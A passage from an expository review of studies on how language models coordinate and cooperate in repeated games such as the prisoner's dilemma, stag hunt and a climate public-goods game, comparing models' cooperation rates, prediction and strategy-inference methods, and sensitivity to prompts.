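Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. Their similar training leads them to make similar choices, so the matches aren't luck in the way that two matching coin tosses are. The models haven't learned from each other either, as they may never have played each other before. Two copies of a model can match often even if neither takes any account of its partner, just as two people who both habitually say heads will often match.

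This kind of similarity helps only if both copies see the options in the same way. If two copies on opposite sides of the wall with the two doors both go left every time, they will always miss each other. More rounds don't help if both follow the same fixed rule, such as "switch after a failure". They need some randomness, or some difference in their instructions, before they can use what happened in earlier rounds.

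Similarity can also make two copies of a model look as though they have learned to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, copies that always make the same choice earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If they both cooperate, an observer can't tell whether each is responding to the other or would have cooperated with anybody. Philosophers disagree about whether a player who knows that her partner will choose as she does has a reason to cooperate even in a single round. She can predict her partner's choice from her own, but she doesn't cause it. Any such reason doesn't come from repetition, and it disappears when the partner is a different model.

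### From one round to ten

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared single rounds with ten-round games whose length the agents were told in advance. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for every agent and gave each one a cooperative or selfish personality that its partner didn't know about. The agents played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each pairing of personalities played 50 single rounds and 20 ten-round games under each set of conditions.

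Two cooperative agents still cooperated fully in the tenth round. In pairs with at least one selfish agent, cooperation was generally lower in the tenth round than in a single-round game. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that repetition does not systematically promote cooperation and often reduces it.

Their comparison is narrower than that conclusion suggests. In the last of ten announced rounds, an agent faces the same payoffs as in a single round and has no later rounds to influence. Any difference in its behavior should come from what has happened so far, or from how the longer prompt describes the game. A cooperative agent that has spent nine rounds with a selfish partner has good reason to stop expecting cooperation, and in a stag hunt it should switch to hares. The result suggests that agents can learn from earlier rounds not to trust each other, but it doesn't show whether the prospect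 of later rounds made them cooperate earlier in the game.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from start to finish, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and showed the full history, and Affonso randomized the names and order of the options.

The models were much more alike in coordination games than in games where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This fits the idea that players who fail to coordinate lack knowledge rather than incentive, since models that all want to match may behave alike even if they differ greatly in their willingness to risk being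 exploited. The coordination score is a rough measure because it combines the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt with matching pennies, in which one player is trying not to match. It also doesn't show whether players in the battle of the sexes take turns getting their preferred outcome or always settle on the same one.

A model's cooperation rate depends partly on its partners. Sixteen of the models, most of them smaller and cheaper, played against each other as well as against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. The highest and lowest rates were therefore measured against different sets of partners.

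The models' responses to their partners' moves are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so less cooperative partners can't explain most of the gap in cooperation. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22.2 percent) than after its partner had cooperated (14.3 percent), which rewards partners for exploiting it.

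Models that behave similarly earlier in the game differ in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round and at least 54 percent of the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth, so it used the announced length of the game. Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues, in which a self-interested player cooperates until the end is near. The model could also be following a simpler rule, such as "defect in the last round", without having worked out why it should cooperate before then.

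Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied backward induction. The model would also have cooperated at about this rate if it had kept copying its partners. If 59 percent of them had cooperated in the ninth round, the response rates above would produce 57 percent cooperation in the tenth. The model may therefore have treated the last round like any other, and we can't tell from these figures whether it valued cooperation for its own sake or was in the habit of returning it.

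People adjust to their incentives over dozens of games, but a language model that starts each game with no record of earlier ones can't. Its developer may change its behaviour between versions, but one version's behaviour is little evidence of how the next will behave. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3.

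### Predicting a partner's next move

Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced social chain of thought, a method that asks a model to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. Kang analyses when this method should succeed. His one-step predictor makes a single best guess about the partner's next action and chooses the best reply to it.

If two such players come to predict each other correctly, their choices in each round eventually form an equilibrium of the stage game. They then match at the two doors and both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

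The theorem assumes that the players learn to predict each other, which is most of the difficulty in coordinating. Players who use fictitious play also choose the best reply to a prediction, yet they may never coordinate. Asking a language model to predict its partner's next move helps only if the model can recognise the pattern its partner is following.

### Inferring a partner's strategy

Kang also analyses agents that try to infer the partner's whole strategy. Each agent has a finite list of strategies the partner might be using, with a probability for each. In every round, it does the following:

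1. It updates the probabilities in light of the partner's last move, as a Bayesian player would.
2. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It works out the best reply to that strategy for the rest of the game and makes the first move.

Kalai and Lehrer's players choose a best reply to all their beliefs at once. Kang argues that drawing a single strategy is a more realistic description of a language model, whose answers vary from one run to the next. The cost of this shortcut has a simple limit. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the strategies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent loses at most

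1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best possible reply to its beliefs. This is the probability that two separate draws would give different strategies. An agent that is 90 percent sure of one strategy and gives the remaining 10 percent to another loses at most 0.18. When it is 99 percent sure, the limit is about 0.02.

As evidence accumulates, the agents predict each other more accurately and lose less by drawing a single strategy. Kang proves that their play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The agents don't have to identify each other's strategies exactly. If several strategies on the list would lead to the same payoffs whatever the agent did from then on, it doesn't matter which one it draws.

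The proof assumes that the partner's true strategy is on the agent's list with a positive probability, that play rules out every strategy that would call for a different plan, and that the agent carries out the plan it selects. The first assumption is stronger than it may seem, because the partner is learning too. Kang replies that even a learner follows a fixed strategy in the technical sense, since its starting beliefs and its method together determine how it responds to every history. That is true, but the other agent's list must then include this complicated strategy. A short list of simple rules such as "always cooperate" and "retaliate for three rounds" might not include "draw a rule from my own list and reply to it".

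### Three methods with the same model

Kang tested these ideas with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B. Two fresh copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, after which the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing each round. The copies either chose directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off, or used one-step prediction or strategy inference. Twenty pairs played each version of each game, and Kang scored their choices in rounds 190 to 200.

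Two of the five games were the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, Promo, two sellers could take turns running promotions. The fourth, Samaritan, paired a helper with a recipient who could work or shirk. In the fifth, Lemons, a seller chose a product's quality while a buyer decided whether to buy.

At first, Kang counted any equilibrium as a success, including mutual defection in the dilemma. One-step prediction and strategy inference both scored 100 percent in all five games. Direct choice did too, except in Lemons, where it scored zero. These high scores show that the pairs reached an equilibrium, but a pair that defected for 200 rounds would have scored the same as one that cooperated throughout.

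He then described a cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect their partner to follow it. In the dilemma, for example, the players were to cooperate, punish an unprovoked defection for three rounds and then cooperate again. The table shows how often both players' choices matched the pattern in the final scored rounds.

| Game | Direct choice | One-step prediction | Strategy inference | Strategy inference, payoffs hidden |
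|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 72.7% |
| Promo | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |

In the last column, the agents had to estimate their payoffs from noisy results. The other two methods never scored above 15 percent under those conditions.

All three methods used the same model, history and description of the cooperative pattern, so the results are good evidence that the procedure matters. They are weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided. In the strategy-inference version, the model only named the strategy it thought its partner was using. The surrounding procedure then simulated a set of possible replies and chose the one that earned the most. In the direct version, the model wasn't allowed to reason at all, so the experiment doesn't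 show how well Qwen would have done if it could think freely about the rest of the game.

Kang attributes the failures to short-sightedness, which makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player cooperates only if she cares about later rounds, but can't explain the zeros in the battle of the sexes. In that game, following the pattern is the best reply in every round, whether the couple always attend one event or take turns. Even an agent that looked only one round ahead would have followed the pattern if it expected its partner to. These agents must have made a different prediction or failed to act on the right one. The score doesn't show whether they missed each other or kept meeting at the wrong event.

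### Does the list replace a shared past?

Goyal and Janssen argued that learning to coordinate always depends on some earlier convention. Kang's experiments don't refute this claim, because his agents share a great deal before the first round. They are copies of one model, have the same list of strategies and descriptions, and both learn from the prompt what to expect.

The list solves part of Goyal and Janssen's problem of how to continue a precedent, because it leaves only a few of the infinitely many rules that fit any history. It can omit rules such as "stay for a hundred rounds and then switch", which people never consider either.

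But players who list the possible rules still have to choose among those that remain. Suppose both agents list only "stay at the same door" and "change doors every round". After one match, both rules fit. If each agent considers the rules equally likely, picks one at random and acts as if the other agent will follow it, each has an even chance of staying, so they match again only half the time. They need either a reason to favour one rule or another lucky match. In the tests of cooperation, the prompt supplied that reason by naming a pattern.

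The direct and one-step agents had the same background and still failed to follow the pattern, so shared expectations weren't enough. The successful agents also had a method for turning an expectation into a plan. Designers who want agents from different companies to cooperate would have to agree on the list, or at least make their lists overlap, before the agents met.

Populations of language models may form such a background themselves. Affonso cites simulations in which many interacting models developed conventions resembling human ones. If newcomers can observe those conventions in use, they can learn from them as well as from a list written by a designer.

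### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Some models cooperate over many rounds without responding much to the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game based on collective action against climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p.

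If each player gives a fair share of 2 units per round, the pool reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. Players who give nothing expect to keep 36 units each at a risk of 10 percent, but only 4 at a risk of 90 percent.

The researchers first had six copies of the same model play together. They did this with five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.20, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Four of them gave roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. In the high-risk games alone, these models would have seemed to be cooperating sensibly to avoid a disaster.

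Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether giving the fair share or giving nothing would earn more on average. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet their contributions stayed almost the same. So ignorance of the incentives can't fully explain why these models kept giving. The fair share may be a focal point for them, since dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds gives 2, one of the three permitted amounts.

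The models adapted poorly to their partners too. In some games, one model played with five programs that never gave anything, and it couldn't reach the target of 120 alone. In others, the programs gave 4 every time and reached the target without help. The best reply in both cases was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently, and two kept giving even after they could no longer affect the outcome. By the earlier test of changing a partner's behaviour, this looks more like habit than intended cooperation, although a model may also have been following what it took to be the purpose of the game.

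Success among copies can be fragile because a group that gives exactly the fair share has no surplus. If one player skips the last round, the pool stops at 118, 2 units short of the target. When the risk of losing all savings is 90 percent, the other players' expected savings then fall from 20 units to 2, and the player who kept the extra 2 units expects only 2.2. In the experiments with mixed groups, a single model that stopped giving in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail. Groups that had given more than they needed could still reach the target.

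Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. Within a group, agents that give less earn more, because all six share the same pool and the same risk. In a population of six, this favours the model that gives least, and groups succeed less often. In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, models that give too little also tend to end up in groups that fail, and the model that gave exactly the fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

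### How much depends on the prompt

The prompt in this game called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues tested whether this wording explained the results. With neutral wording, the models still gave at zero risk. Most gave less at zero risk once the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered, so some of the apparent generosity came from leaving the goal unstated. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded properly to the risk, giving little when it was low and the fair share when it was high.

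Aharon and colleagues found a similar mixture of large and small effects. When they told models to answer as people from Nottingham paired with someone else from there, the models nearly always chose Saturday night and coordinated better than people did on this question. The same instruction had no effect on the question about states. On that question, telling the models to choose the option most unlike the others made them settle on Ontario, the only option in Canada. They then matched each other about as well as people did, although people had coordinated on Florida.

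Buscemi and colleagues found that agents' assigned personalities determined whether they cooperated fully in the tenth round or much less. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one, exchanging messages in English lowered cooperation in a single stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, but being able to talk raised it in the last round of a ten-round game.

Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in his prompts but did not do so at scale, so his cooperation rates show how each model behaves under one style of instruction. The same model may cooperate more or less when a company deploys it with its own instructions. Even two copies of a model may be unable to predict each other's choices if one operator tells its copy to cooperate and another tells its copy to look after itself.
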